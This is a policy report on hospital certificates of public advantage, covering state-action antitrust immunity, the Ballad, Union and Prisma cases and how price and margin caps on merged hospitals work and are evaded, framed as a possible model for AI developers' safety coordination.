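# Hospital certificates of public advantage as a model for state-supervised AI safety coordination

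## What a certificate of public advantage is and why it blocks antitrust suits

A certificate of public advantage (COPA) is a state approval that lets hospitals merge or collaborate without facing an antitrust suit. The state gives up competition between the hospitals and promises to supervise them instead, usually by limiting their prices and checking the quality of their care. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage (COPA)* attributes the immunity to "replacing competition with state regulation and Active Supervision."

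COPAs interest people who want rival AI developers to coordinate on safety, for instance by testing models jointly or agreeing to delay a risky line of development. Such agreements between competitors carry antitrust risk. For about three decades, states have used COPAs to remove that risk for hospitals that accept state oversight.

Lawyers call the hospitals' own contract a cooperative agreement, and the COPA is the state's approval of it. Virginia uses "cooperative agreement" for the whole arrangement. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Hospital Mergers and Public Accountability* (2018) lists state antitrust enforcement, global budgets and direct rate regulation as other ways for states to deal with powerful hospitals. Under a COPA, unlike these alternatives, the state approves the merger and shields it from antitrust enforcement.

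### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination . . . or conspiracy, in restraint of trade," which includes agreements between competitors to set prices or divide up customers. The Clayton Act, also a federal law, bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces antitrust law, reviews hospital mergers under the Clayton Act and sues to stop some of them.

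A merger of a town's only two hospitals is one of the clearest targets for a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) antitrust suit. In April 2011 the FTC sued to stop Phoebe Putney Health System from acquiring Palmyra Park Hospital, the only other hospital in Albany, Georgia. The FTC (2013) alleged that the combined hospital could charge commercial health plans more, at the expense of patients and local employers.

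A state may approve a hospital merger even if it presumes the merger would harm competition. In 2025 Indiana reviewed Union Hospital's plan to acquire Terre Haute Regional Hospital. The Indiana Department of Health's *Application for Certificate of Public Advantage Determination* (2025) found the deal "presumptively anticompetitive" because it would create a monopoly in inpatient acute care in Vigo County. It also found that the hospitals could not rebut this presumption with the usual antitrust defenses. The department still approved the merger under the state's COPA law, relying on the hospitals' commitments and its own future oversight.

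FTC staff (2022) point out in a policy paper for state lawmakers that hospitals don't need a certificate if their merger would pass ordinary antitrust review. Certificates therefore go mostly to the mergers that create the most market power. Any assessment of what happened after these mergers has to account for that selection.

### How hospitals and insurers settle prices

Few American patients bargain with a hospital over its price. Federal programs such as Medicare, the public insurance for older people, set their own rates. For people with private insurance, usually through an employer, the hospital and the insurer negotiate a contract. Much of the harm that antitrust enforcers fear from a merger comes through that negotiation.

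A hospital wants a place in the insurer's network, the list of providers that members can use at lower cost, because the network brings it patients. The insurer wants a network that employers will pay for. In a town with two comparable hospitals, the insurer can threaten to leave one out because it could still sell a plan that includes the other, so each hospital keeps its demands down. Once the two merge, an insurer that leaves out the merged system has no local hospital to offer, and the threat loses most of its force.

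The merged hospital can then demand higher rates from insurers. According to FTC staff, insurers pass these on as higher premiums, copayments and deductibles, and employees bear some of the cost through lower wages. The staff say this happens with nonprofit hospitals as well as for-profit ones.

Union Health, the parent of the acquiring hospital in Terre Haute, argued that its monopoly could not raise prices. According to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*, the company said that health insurance plans determine the price for 98.4% of its patients, that federal programs would continue to set their own rates, and that commercial plans would continue to negotiate hard. The argument holds for patients whose rates the government sets, because the merger does not change those rates. For the same reason, economists who study these mergers look mainly at commercial prices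 rather than Medicare's. For commercially insured patients, the argument depends on insurers still having somewhere else to send them, which is the point in dispute. FTC staff estimated that the merged system would hold nearly 74% of the county's commercially insured inpatient business.

### State-action immunity

A state legislature can suspend its own antitrust law but not federal antitrust law, and Virginia's legislators drafted their statute with that limit in mind. The Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-5385* makes approved and supervised agreements immune under Virginia's antitrust law, but for federal law it states only an "intention" that they be immune.

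Whether a certificate blocks federal antitrust suits depends on state-action immunity, a doctrine that federal judges created. Under this doctrine, federal antitrust law does not reach private conduct if the state has clearly chosen to regulate that conduct in place of competition and actively supervises it. Four Supreme Court decisions cover most of the doctrine relevant here.

The doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which a California raisin grower and packer challenged a state program that let growers sell only 30% of their standard crop freely. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the program because the Sherman Act prohibits "individual and not state action." Growers had proposed the scheme and voted on it, but a state commission had to approve it after a public hearing, and the state enforced it with criminal penalties. The Court also warned that a state cannot create immunity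 just by authorizing private parties to break the law, and later courts have repeated this warning many times.

That warning did not specify how much a state must do. The U.S. Supreme Court answered with a two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) (*Midcal*). The restraint on competition must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy," and the state itself must actively supervise the policy. California's wine-pricing law passed the first part but failed the second, because the state punished wholesalers who sold below the prices that producers had filed but neither set those prices nor reviewed whether they were reasonable. Justice Powell called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

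The Albany merger became the leading case on clear articulation. Georgia had given local hospital authorities a general power to acquire property, and the authority in Albany argued that anticompetitive acquisitions were a foreseeable use of that power. The justices unanimously disagreed, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* (2013). A general power to buy hospitals did not amount to a state policy of letting the authorities buy their competitors.

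Active supervision got its fullest treatment two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). A state licensing board, six of whose eight members had to be practicing dentists, had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, and the Court refused it immunity because nobody in state government had supervised the campaign. Justice Kennedy's opinion gives four fixed requirements:

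- The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or change it.
- The state must actually decide, since a mere possibility of supervision does not count.
- The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

Beyond these, the inquiry is flexible, and a state need not involve itself day to day. Justice Kennedy wrote that the question is whether the conduct counts as the state's own, not whether it is "efficient, well functioning, or wise." A COPA can therefore produce poor results for patients and still block a federal suit, as long as the state keeps supervising it. How often and how closely officials must supervise remains unsettled. James Blumstein, a professor of law and health policy at Vanderbilt, predicted in the FTC's *Workshop Transcript* (2019) that this would be the next battleground.

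### How COPA laws are built to pass the test

The two-part test explains the odd, declaratory style of COPA statutes. The Tennessee Code's *§ 68-11-1303. Cooperative agreements* (2017) opens by making it state policy "to displace competition among hospitals with regulation." In legal terms, this is the clear articulation that Georgia lacked. The same passage addresses the second part of the test by committing the state to supervise that regulation "to the fullest extent required by law," and it names state-action immunity as a purpose.

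Tennessee added this language in 2015. According to the insurer Amerigroup's comments to the state, an amendment that year extended the original 1993 act to mergers, added the policy of displacing competition and required active supervision. The amendment came two years after the Albany ruling and in the same year as the dental ruling. Virginia's equivalent, *§ 15.2-5384.1* of the Code of Virginia, states an intent "to supplant competition with a regulatory program" and makes the state health commissioner responsible for active supervision.

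A state can meet the first part of the test with a declaration, but the second part requires staff, reports and powers. Indiana's terms for Union Health are one attempt to meet it. Union must report every year, meet the department every quarter, and open its records and employees to inspection, so that officials can review the substance of what it does. It also needs written approval before it starts billing at hospital rates for services at sites that don't currently bill as hospitals, which gives the department a veto over at least one way of raising prices. The supervisor is a public agency rather than a hospital. Any outside monitor must be free of conflicts of interest, and Union pays for all of the supervision.

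In Tennessee, an agreement becomes invalid if the health department finds that the hospitals have not shown benefits that outweigh the harm. Under the Tennessee Code (2019), active supervision then continues until the hospitals have finished separating.

The immunity covers only what the state's COPA law authorizes. In 2020, Prisma Health persuaded South Carolina to extend a certificate, issued to its predecessor in the 1990s, to hospitals Prisma wanted to buy from a competitor. Another competitor sued, and an administrative court held that the extension fell outside the purposes of the COPA law. Prisma dropped the purchase. FTC staff knew of no earlier ruling that a change to a COPA had failed under the state-action doctrine.

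### From the 1990s to Indiana

Most of the statutes date from the 1990s. Tennessee and Montana passed theirs in 1993, and South Carolina in 1994. Blumstein reads them as resistance to two federal changes. From the 1970s the Supreme Court had made clear that the professions were not exempt from antitrust law, and in the 1980s Congress dismantled much of federal health planning, under which officials tried to prevent wasteful duplication among hospitals. COPA laws let states keep some of that planning. But hospitals largely avoided them for about twenty years. Blumstein attributes this to fear of intrusive oversight, since the Supreme Court had insisted on real supervision. Hospitals came back once the FTC started winning merger cases and supervision looked like the lesser burden.

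The dates of the approvals fit this story reasonably well. The list below follows the one compiled by FTC staff, with Indiana added.

| Approved | State | Health system |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Minnesota | HealthSpan |
| 1995 | North Carolina | Mission Health |
| 1996 | Montana | Benefis Health |
| 1997 | South Carolina | Palmetto Health (now part of Prisma) |
| 2009 | Maine | MaineHealth |
| 2016 | West Virginia | Cabell Huntington Hospital |
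| 2018 | Tennessee and Virginia | Ballad Health |
| 2020 | Texas | Hendrick Health |
| 2020 | Texas | Shannon Health |
| 2025 | Indiana | Union Health |

A certificate can end an antitrust case quickly, as one did in West Virginia. In November 2015 the FTC filed a complaint against the merger of Cabell Huntington Hospital and St. Mary's Medical Center, the only two hospitals in Huntington. The legislature passed a COPA law in March 2016, while the case was pending, and a state authority then approved the hospitals' application. By July the FTC had dismissed its complaint. The hospitals did not merge until 2018, so the FTC dropped its case on the promise of state supervision, before there was a merged hospital to supervise.

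By August 2022, FTC staff knew of nine states that had approved hospital mergers through COPAs. They counted ten approved COPAs but listed only nine hospital systems, probably because Ballad Health needed approval from both Tennessee and Virginia. Seven of the ten COPAs joined the only two general hospitals serving a local area. In the other three cases, some significant competition survived, though the merged hospitals still had dominant market shares.

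Indiana's approval in November 2025 brings the count to at least ten states and at least eleven certificates. The two Terre Haute hospitals completed their merger that December (Becker's Hospital Review, *Union Health, HCA Indiana hospital finalize merger*, 2025). The Source on Healthcare counts nineteen states with a COPA law, including Indiana, and five more that have repealed theirs. Indiana does not accept applications made after May 13, 2025. Tennessee legislators were considering changes to their state's act in the spring of 2026, when the FTC (2026) wrote to one of them about the likely effects on competition.

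These laws are written to cover much more than mergers. The Tennessee Code's *§ 68-11-1302. Part definitions* (2019) includes agreements between hospitals on planning, pricing and contracting, and on sharing patients, staff or laboratories. Such agreements are closer to what AI developers would want, since they would coordinate while remaining separate companies. However, there is little record of these looser arrangements, and the best-known one ended in a merger. The only two general hospitals in Asheville, North Carolina, agreed under the state's COPA law in December 1995 to collaborate on certain activities, then amended the agreement in 1998 and merged.

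## How a certificate is won, and why the FTC opposes it

In April 2014 Wellmont Health System, which ran six hospitals in northeast Tennessee and southwest Virginia, began looking for a partner. It sent 22 requests for proposals and received nine proposals. A year later it chose Mountain States Health Alliance, the other large hospital system in the region and its competitor since the late 1990s. HealthExec's *FTC recommends rejecting Virginia hospital merger* reports an FTC estimate that the merged system would control 71% of the market in the area both systems served.

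Mountain States Health Alliance and Wellmont Health System acknowledged in their *Application for a Letter Authorizing Cooperative Agreement* (2016) that without state approval their merger "would likely be challenged under state and federal antitrust laws." They made the merger conditional on getting a COPA from Tennessee and a cooperative agreement from Virginia. The dispute that followed raised most of the arguments for and against COPAs.

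### The balancing test

Both states use a balancing test. The health department must approve a merger if its likely benefits outweigh the likely disadvantages of less competition. The hospitals carry the burden of proof.

Tennessee requires more proof than Virginia. Its standard is "clear and convincing evidence," which its courts describe as evidence that removes any serious or substantial doubt. Virginia requires only a preponderance of the evidence, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Ballad Health Cooperative Agreement*. Under that standard, the benefits need only be more likely than not to outweigh the harm. Both states approved the merger, so the difference did not decide the outcome, but it may have given Tennessee more bargaining power over the terms.

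Tennessee's statute allows the health department to issue a COPA only "after consultation with and agreement from" the attorney general, who therefore has a veto. In Virginia, the attorney general only advised on this application. The Southwest Virginia Health Authority, a regional public body, reviewed it first and recommended approval, and the state health commissioner then made the decision.

Under both laws, it counts against a merger if the hospitals could get the same benefits in a way that restricts competition less, such as a joint venture or a merger with a system outside the region. This became one of the main points of dispute because Wellmont had received eight other offers.

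### From filing to merger

The hospitals filed in both states on February 16, 2016. That spring a Tennessee advisory group of 16 people from the region held five listening sessions and recommended health measures for the Index, the yearly score the state uses to judge whether the merger still benefits the public. The state also held six public hearings.

In September 2016, after a 3–0 vote by the commissioners, FTC staff sent Virginia a written comment opposing the merger (FTC, 2016). They sent a similar comment to Tennessee in November. Holston Medical Group, the insurer Amerigroup and a group of academic economists also filed comments opposing the Tennessee application. The hospitals replied to these comments, and FTC staff answered the replies in January 2017.

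The Southwest Virginia Health Authority recommended approval in December 2016, but Virginia then waited for Tennessee to act. The Virginia Department of Health's *Application Review Process* lists five extensions of Virginia's deadline, all at the hospitals' request. Tennessee did not consider the application complete until May 2017, fifteen months after the filing, and approved it on September 19. The hospitals then revised their Virginia commitments twice. On October 23 the Virginia attorney general's office sent the health commissioner, Marissa Levine, its advice and an economic report by Robert Town and the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. She approved the merger with conditions a week later. Tennessee issued its certificate on January 31, 2018, and the two systems became Ballad Health.

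Levine said the two systems had separately "failed to provide meaningful, visible benefits to the people of Southwest Virginia," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia health commission conditionally approves Wellmont, MSHA merger*. The formal finding was that the benefits would likely outweigh the harm "if the applicants meet and comply with the conditions" (quoted in Robertson 2017). Tennessee officials wrote in the Tennessee Department of Health's *Tennessee Issues Certificate of Public Advantage for Wellmont, Mountain States* that the public benefit had to outweigh "any downsides of the creation of a monopoly of services."

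These findings were forecasts. The merger was certain to reduce competition immediately, but most of the benefits depended on what Ballad would do over the next ten years.

### Rural hospitals

Small rural hospitals were central to the application. Most of the two systems' rural hospitals in Virginia averaged 30 patients a day or fewer, and none filled more than 37% of its licensed beds. Medicare paid low rates in the region, many patients had no insurance, and the population was stagnant or shrinking. In 2015 the two systems spent more than $19.5 million to keep inpatient care available in smaller communities. Wellmont had closed a hospital in Lee County, Virginia, in 2013. The systems said savings from the merger would let them keep covering these losses, and they promised to keep every hospital open as a "clinical and health care institution" for at least five years.

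FTC staff answered with the two systems' own accounts in the *Federal Trade Commission Staff Supplemental Submission to the Tennessee Department of Health* (2017). They calculated that in fiscal year 2015 Mountain States had a surplus of about $55 million on revenue of about $1 billion. Wellmont had a surplus of $16 million on revenue of $813 million. These system-wide figures already included losses at the rural hospitals. The hospitals often mentioned their combined debt of nearly $1.5 billion, but they also had $3.3 billion in assets. The staff added that small hospitals send patients to the systems' large ones, so a rural hospital that loses money on its own books can still be worth keeping.

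The staff also pointed out that a "clinical and health care institution" did not have to be a hospital, so the merged system could have ended many services at a site and still kept its promise.

In their 2022 policy paper, FTC staff argued that a failing hospital does not need a COPA, because the agency is unlikely to challenge a merger that is the only way to keep the hospital open. They also wrote that in the last four COPA mergers the agency had investigated, the hospitals had enough money to continue independently.

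This is a good answer to a hospital that says it will close next year without a merger. Mountain States and Wellmont mostly argued instead that many small hospitals were slowly declining inside systems that were still solvent, and such systems would probably not count as failing. The FTC's assurance also only describes how it usually uses its discretion, while a COPA gives legal protection. Ballad Health has since said that several hospitals in the region faced insolvency before the merger, which could be true even though both parent systems were making money.

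### Duplicated services

The hospitals also argued that competition wasted money. Each system had built services that the other already offered, in a region with too few patients to fill them, and the hospitals blamed this duplication for part of their debt. They said the duplication also made specialists harder to support. The region had a high rate of diabetes but too few endocrinologists, the doctors who specialize in treating it. A single system, they argued, could pool its patients and employ specialists whom neither could support alone.

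FTC staff replied that Tennessee and Virginia had already decided the services were needed when they granted certificates of need (CONs), the separate permits both states require to open or expand a health facility. The hospitals answered that demand could have changed since then. FTC staff agreed that it could have, but said the hospitals had not shown that it had for any particular service.

The 2022 paper adds that apparent duplication can help patients. A second scanner shortens waits and provides a backup when the first one breaks. Savings from removing duplication often come from closing facilities and cutting jobs, which conflicts with promises to protect both. Mountain States and Wellmont promised to preserve local jobs, but they also acknowledged in their application that the merger would eliminate some positions.

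### Reinvested savings and population health

The hospitals' most attractive offer was money. They promised to spend at least the following amounts over ten years, except for the last, which was approximate:

- $75 million on population health, meaning the health of the whole community and not just of hospital patients
- $140 million on specialty services, including addiction treatment, mental health care and care for children
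- $85 million on medical research and training
- $150 million on a shared system for patient records

This comes to about $450 million. The region needed the money. For example, the death rate from drug poisoning was above the state average in all eleven Virginia counties in the service area. The hospitals argued that a locally governed system would keep the savings in the region.

FTC staff noticed that the hospitals had made the spending depend on the savings, describing the funds as "available only through synergies generated by the merger." If the savings fell short, the spending probably would too. To show that this was a real risk, the staff cited several studies of earlier mergers. In one, by the consulting firm Strategy&, only 41% of hospitals acquired between 1998 and 2008 later outperformed their local peers.

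They also questioned whether the hospitals needed to merge to do this work. According to the 2022 paper, hospitals can improve population health on their own and usually do. The hospitals had given a reasonable answer in 2016, when they said that the Southwest Virginia Health Authority had no other source of funding for its goals, and that FTC staff had not explained where such large sums would come from if the states refused the merger.

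One of the other eight bidders might have provided the money. FTC staff complained that the hospitals never compared those offers with their own plan. The hospitals said none of the offers was still active and confidentiality agreements kept them from sharing the details, but FTC staff saw no sign that the hospitals had asked the bidders for permission to share them. Tennessee and Virginia therefore approved the merger without a full public comparison of the alternatives, although the law made the alternatives relevant and put the burden of proof on the hospitals.

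### Regulation in place of competition

Finally, the hospitals argued that the states would control the merged system. It would have to keep price increases under a cap and report regularly to officials, who could end the agreement if necessary.

FTC staff doubted that the price cap would cover enough of the market, since the hospitals' proposal excluded about 200 smaller insurers and other payers. They also doubted that insurers would report violations, because after the merger an insurer would have little choice but to contract with Ballad and might fear retaliation. In testimony to the Virginia authority, an FTC official argued that a successful cap would make harm to quality more likely, since a hospital that cannot raise its prices can still increase its profits by spending less on care.

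FTC staff also warned that the merger would be hard to undo if the promises failed. The hospitals had to submit a plan for separating again, but the staff thought the two systems were unlikely to become real competitors again after years of integration.

### The hospitals' answer to the FTC

Mountain States Health Alliance and Wellmont Health System's *Response by Applicants to Federal Trade Commission Staff Submission* (2016) accused FTC staff of applying the wrong law and called the staff's preference for competition "legally irrelevant." Virginia's legislature had decided to allow some anticompetitive mergers in the southwest of the state if their benefits were large enough.

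The distinction affects which benefits count. Under the federal merger guidelines of the time, savings counted only if the hospitals could not achieve them without the merger, and they had to be large enough to reverse the harm to customers in the affected market. A new addiction clinic would therefore do little to justify higher prices for insured surgery patients. Virginia's law let the commissioner weigh the clinic against the higher prices.

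The hospitals had a precedent from June 2016, when the West Virginia Health Care Authority approved the merger in Huntington despite very similar objections from FTC staff, reasoning that "this is not a federal antitrust case." The hospitals also quoted Julie Brill, who as an FTC commissioner had dissented earlier that year from a federal statement on South Carolina's certificate-of-need law. Brill doubted that the antitrust agencies knew enough to judge a state's other health goals, and she pointed out that competition does not move resources to people who cannot afford care.

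FTC staff did not dispute that state policy governed the decision. They replied that the state laws called for officials to weigh the harm from lost competition, which officials could not do without first estimating it. The hospitals had dismissed the staff's market share figures as "not informative" but had offered no estimate of their own.

Both sides' legal positions are hard to fault. A state may value rural access or addiction treatment more than low prices, and antitrust law gives it no way to act on that preference. But a state cannot know whether such benefits are worth having unless it has estimated the harm that comes with them. The hospitals told Virginia that they did not foresee any harm to cost, quality or access, which left the state with no harms to weigh against the benefits.

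Some of those who would pay if prices rose supported the hospitals' merger. Eastman Chemical, an employer in the region, said it could help keep care affordable, and several smaller businesses wrote in favor. Their support is evidence of real local demand for the merger, but it is weaker evidence about prices, because employers see insurance premiums and not the contracts between insurers and hospitals. Amerigroup, an insurer that did negotiate with hospitals, opposed the merger.

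### Other contested applications

FTC opposition has not usually stopped an approval. In a September 2020 comment, FTC staff told Texas that the Hendrick and Shannon mergers would probably raise prices, reduce quality and depress nurses' wages. Texas approved both mergers the next month, on terms that were mainly rate review and reporting.

SUNY Upstate Medical University and Crouse Health System, both in Syracuse, New York, announced in July 2022 that they would seek a COPA for their proposed merger. FTC staff opposed the merger, and the hospitals dropped it in early 2023.

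In Indiana, Union Health needed two attempts to acquire Terre Haute Regional Hospital. It withdrew its first application in November 2024, nine days before the state's expected decision, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's *IDOH passes hospital merger*. KFF Health News reported that residents and the FTC had sent the state many objections about prices, choice and emergency travel times. Christopher Garmon, an economist who studies COPAs, told the outlet that the application probably would not have been approved.

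Union applied again in February 2025. FTC staff filed another comment in March, and the state's attorney general also raised concerns, which Union Health tried to answer in *Union Hospital Emphasizes The Vital Need To Join Forces* (2025). The health department approved the revised application that November. According to a statement quoted in Giant FM's *IDOH approves Union Regional hospital merger*, the merger would lower prices "because of the strict operating terms and conditions that Union accepted." Union now runs both hospitals under the certificate. It scheduled its first annual public listening session for March 2026, according to Union Health's *Healthier, together*.

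No state formally refused a certificate in any of these cases. The unsuccessful applications ended when the hospitals withdrew, and Union's withdrawal gave it time to return with a revised proposal. A state can win substantial concessions before approval, because the hospitals need its consent and can still operate as separate businesses if the merger doesn't go ahead. Once they have merged, the state will find it much harder to refuse them anything.

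### How far a certificate reaches

Hospitals have also tried to extend existing certificates to cover new purchases. In South Carolina, Prisma Health wanted to use a 23-year-old certificate, issued for the merger of two Columbia hospitals, to buy three hospitals from LifePoint Health, a for-profit company. Maynard Nexsen's *Latest Developments in Health Care Consolidation* warned that the purchase would make Prisma the only provider of hospital-based acute care in four counties. The law firm also reported that LifePoint apparently did not want to undergo the public review that a new certificate would require.

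In its original application in the 1990s, Prisma's predecessor told the state that rival hospitals in the area would limit its market power. One of the most important was Providence Health, which LifePoint later acquired and then agreed to sell to Prisma. Lexington Medical Center, another rival, brought the lawsuit that stopped the extension. Prisma lost a $10 million down payment when it gave up the deal, according to The Sumter Item's *Prisma abandons plan to buy 3 more SC hospitals*.

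The ruling means that a state cannot treat an old certificate as a general license to grow. But a competitor had to sue to establish this, after the state's health department had agreed to the extension. In a town where a COPA has already removed the last competitor, there may be no one with the same reason to sue.

In Louisiana, the dispute was about whether hospitals with a COPA must tell the federal government that they are merging. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies planning large mergers to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing. LCMC Health bought three hospitals from HCA Healthcare for a reported $150 million under a Louisiana COPA without notifying either agency. The FTC told LCMC to halt the acquisition and submit to review or risk penalties of at least $46,517 a day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *LCMC Health petitions courts to toss FTC review*.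 LCMC sued in April 2023, and the state sided with it.

The FTC argued that notification was only a procedure. According to JD Supra, the agency's position was that a COPA might stop it from challenging a merger, but the hospitals still had to file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2023) granted summary judgment to the hospitals and the state, so LCMC did not have to file. A lawyer quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Federal judge sides with LCMC Health, Louisiana over FTC's challenge* cautioned that the ruling partly depended on the details of Louisiana's COPA. She expected the FTC to appeal and thought another district court might decide differently.

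Where courts follow this ruling, the FTC loses its guaranteed notice of a COPA merger and the waiting period in which to examine it. The hospitals would then have to pass only the state's review before closing. FTC staff gathered much of their evidence against the Ballad merger in an investigation that lasted more than two years before the merger closed.

### Which mergers seek certificates

A COPA application is slow and public, and it commits the hospitals to years of supervision. Hospitals have little reason to accept this unless antitrust law could block their merger, so the applicants are mainly close competitors that could probably have survived separately.

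Selection often begins before anyone applies, because legislatures have passed COPA laws with particular mergers in mind. Virginia's governor signed its law on April 15, 2015, according to the Southwest Virginia Health Authority's *A Review of The Commonwealth of Virginia Application* (2016). Wellmont and Mountain States agreed to pursue their merger that month. Theirs is the only cooperative agreement proposed and approved under the law, according to the Virginia Register of Regulations. Indiana passed its law in 2021 to allow a possible merger in Terre Haute, and West Virginia had earlier passed one for the hospitals in Huntington.

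Hospitals can also influence the standard they must meet. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Tennessee Grants Certificate of Public Advantage for Wellmont, Mountain States* says the two systems had "agreed through the legislative process" to the clear and convincing standard, which is a demanding one. Still, by the time a health department weighs the evidence, the legislature may already have shown that it wants the merger.

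## How price limits on a merged hospital work and how they are evaded

A merger removes the rival that helped hold down a hospital's prices, so a state that approves a COPA usually puts a financial limit on the merged hospital instead. The certificates described in the 2022 FTC staff paper used five main kinds of limit, sometimes in combination.

| Limit | What the state restricts | Health systems |
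|---|---|---|
| Margin cap | Profit as a share of revenue | Mission Health; MaineHealth (one hospital only) |
| Cost cap | Growth in the cost of treating a patient | Mission Health |
| Revenue cap | The revenue a hospital may collect | Benefis Health |
| Cap on price increases | Growth in prices | Ballad Health |
| Rate review | Rates that officials find unjustified | Cabell Huntington, Hendrick, Shannon |

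### Margin caps

A margin cap limits the share of its revenue that a hospital may keep as profit. If m is the permitted margin, then:

allowed revenue = cost / (1 − m)

Under a 5% cap on profit margin, a hospital with costs of $95 million may take in up to $100 million. If its costs rise to $104.5 million, its allowed revenue rises to $110 million. With the same number of patients, the hospital can raise its prices by 10% without breaching the cap. Its profit also grows, from $5 million to $5.5 million.

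North Carolina put a margin cap on Mission Health, the system formed by Asheville's only two general hospitals. In 2011 the state published *An Economic Analysis of the Certificate of Public Advantage (COPA) Agreement*, a review it had commissioned from Gregory Vistnes, an economist who had worked at both federal antitrust agencies. Vistnes (2011) explained that regulators tend to choose margin caps when they cannot easily observe a firm's costs. A margin cap automatically lets a firm raise its prices to match increases in the cost of drugs or wages, but it also rewards a hospital for costs it could have avoided.

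Vistnes argued that raising prices and spending the extra money can suit a nonprofit hospital very well, since it has no shareholders to pay. The hospital can use the money for renovations, higher salaries, new equipment or another clinic. Some of this spending helps patients, but people with private insurance pay for it even if they would rather have lower prices.

A margin cap also applies to the average across all of a hospital's patients. Hospitals generally earn thin margins on patients covered by Medicare or by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Suppose a hospital receives $60 million from these programs, at no profit, and $40 million from commercial insurers. A 5% cap allows it $5 million in profit, and it can make all of that on the commercial patients, at a margin of 12.5%. Medicare and Medicaid made up about 63% of Mission's gross revenue in 2008,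 compared with about half at the highly rated hospitals that helped set its benchmark. Mission therefore had room to charge commercial insurers more than those hospitals did and still report a similar margin.

### Cost caps

The usual remedy for inflated costs is to cap them too. Under Mission's certificate, the hospital's cost per "adjusted patient discharge" could not grow faster than a national price index for hospitals. This measure covered both inpatient stays and outpatient visits. Because a visit involves much less care than a stay, the state converted outpatient care into equivalent inpatient discharges by dividing outpatient revenue by the average revenue from an inpatient discharge.

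This conversion created a loophole because a hospital could lower its measured cost per discharge by raising outpatient prices. Take a hospital with 1,200 inpatient discharges at $1,000 each, outpatient revenue of $400,000 and total costs of $1.28 million. Its outpatient revenue counts as 400 discharges, for a total of 1,600 at a cost of $800 each. If the hospital raises outpatient prices by 20%, its outpatient revenue rises to $480,000, which counts as 480 discharges. The same $1.28 million is now divided among 1,680 discharges, at $762 each. The hospital looks almost 5% more efficient, although it has treated the same patients at the same cost. Vistnes reported the same fall, from $800 to $762, in his own example.

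Mission's gross outpatient revenue grew by about 77% between 2004 and 2009, while its inpatient revenue grew by about 57%. This is weak evidence of gaming, because hospitals across the country were shifting from inpatient to outpatient care. Vistnes recommended capping inpatient and outpatient costs separately, so that the state would not need to convert one into the other.

### Revenue caps

Under a revenue cap, a hospital cannot earn more by spending more, but it can still change which patients it treats and where. If the cap is a fixed total, the hospital can treat fewer patients at higher prices. If officials adjust the total for how many patients the hospital treats and how sick they are, the hospital gains by recording patients as sicker than before, or by moving profitable services to a site the cap doesn't cover.

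Montana used a revenue cap for Benefis Health, which combined the only two general hospitals in Great Falls. The economist Thomas McCarthy estimated that the merger would save nearly $10 million a year and designed the cap to pass those savings on through lower prices. Mark Callister, the lawyer who oversaw the certificate for the state, told the FTC's 2019 workshop that he and McCarthy were "frankly surprised" by how well the cap worked. Later price studies broadly support him. But the cap needed frequent adjustment, and Callister said getting price data from Blue Cross, the state's largest private insurer, was not easy.

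### Caps on price increases

A state can also limit prices directly. Vistnes wanted North Carolina to replace Mission's margin cap with a limit of this kind, calculated in three steps:

1. Measure the hospital's output, giving more weight to complex cases.
2. Add up what commercial insurers actually paid for it.
3. Divide the payments by the output to get an average price, and limit how fast that price may grow.

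He would have done this separately for inpatient and outpatient care, and only in the markets the merger affected. The limit could follow price growth at comparable hospitals that still faced competition. The merged hospital could then no longer justify higher prices by spending more or by buying a less profitable hospital.

A cap on price growth doesn't lower the starting price. Vistnes acknowledged that his proposal would lock in any excessive rates Mission was already charging. A separate cap for each insurer wouldn't limit the first price charged to a new insurer, because there would be no earlier price to measure growth from. The hospital could set that first price very high, and the prospect might keep new insurers out of the area.

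The hospital can also raise prices the cap doesn't cover. For example, it might offer an insurer the regulated price for hospital care only if the insurer also accepts expensive contracts for the system's doctors or clinics. Economists call this regulatory evasion. Vistnes's main remedy was to ban the hospital from tying its services together, although he warned that firms find ways to imply such a condition without writing it down. He also considered making Mission use separate negotiating teams for its regulated and unregulated services, but he thought this was cumbersome and worth trying only if the ban failed.

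Palmetto Health in South Carolina promised to reduce its charges in each of its first five years. According to research presented at the FTC workshop, the state dropped the price and cost conditions in 2003 but kept a right to set a price ceiling if Palmetto's operating margins rose unexpectedly. A hospital can avoid triggering that ceiling the same way it evades a margin cap, by spending the extra revenue.

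### Rate review

In rate review, officials judge whether the hospital's rates are justified without relying on a fixed formula. They can notice things a formula would miss, such as a price increase moved from one service to another. But the hospital knows its costs far better than they do, and it can still change the mix of services it provides at the approved rates.

The method therefore depends on enough skilled staff. Soon after West Virginia approved the Huntington merger, the legislature halved the reviewing authority's funding, according to FTC staff.

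### Limits on one hospital in a larger system

Maine's certificate shows how a limit can fail even if the hospital it covers obeys it. In 2009 MaineHealth acquired Southern Maine Medical Center, about 20 miles from its flagship hospital in Portland. The state capped the acquired hospital's operating margin and required it to reduce expenses, but put no conditions on the flagship or on MaineHealth's other hospitals.

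An insurer that needs both hospitals in its network cares about the total bill. If the merger strengthens the system's bargaining position, the system can raise prices at whichever hospital the state does not regulate. Suppose the system wants another $10 million a year. It could get this by raising prices just 2.5% at an unregulated flagship with $400 million in revenue, and the acquired hospital's accounts would still show full compliance. Raising the same amount at an acquired hospital with $100 million in revenue would take a 10% increase, which officials would notice much more easily.

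Researchers later found large price increases at the Portland flagship while the certificate was in force. Maine could have avoided this gap by applying the price limit to every hospital in the system, although a wider limit creates other problems, as it did in North Carolina.

### Mission Health's caps in practice

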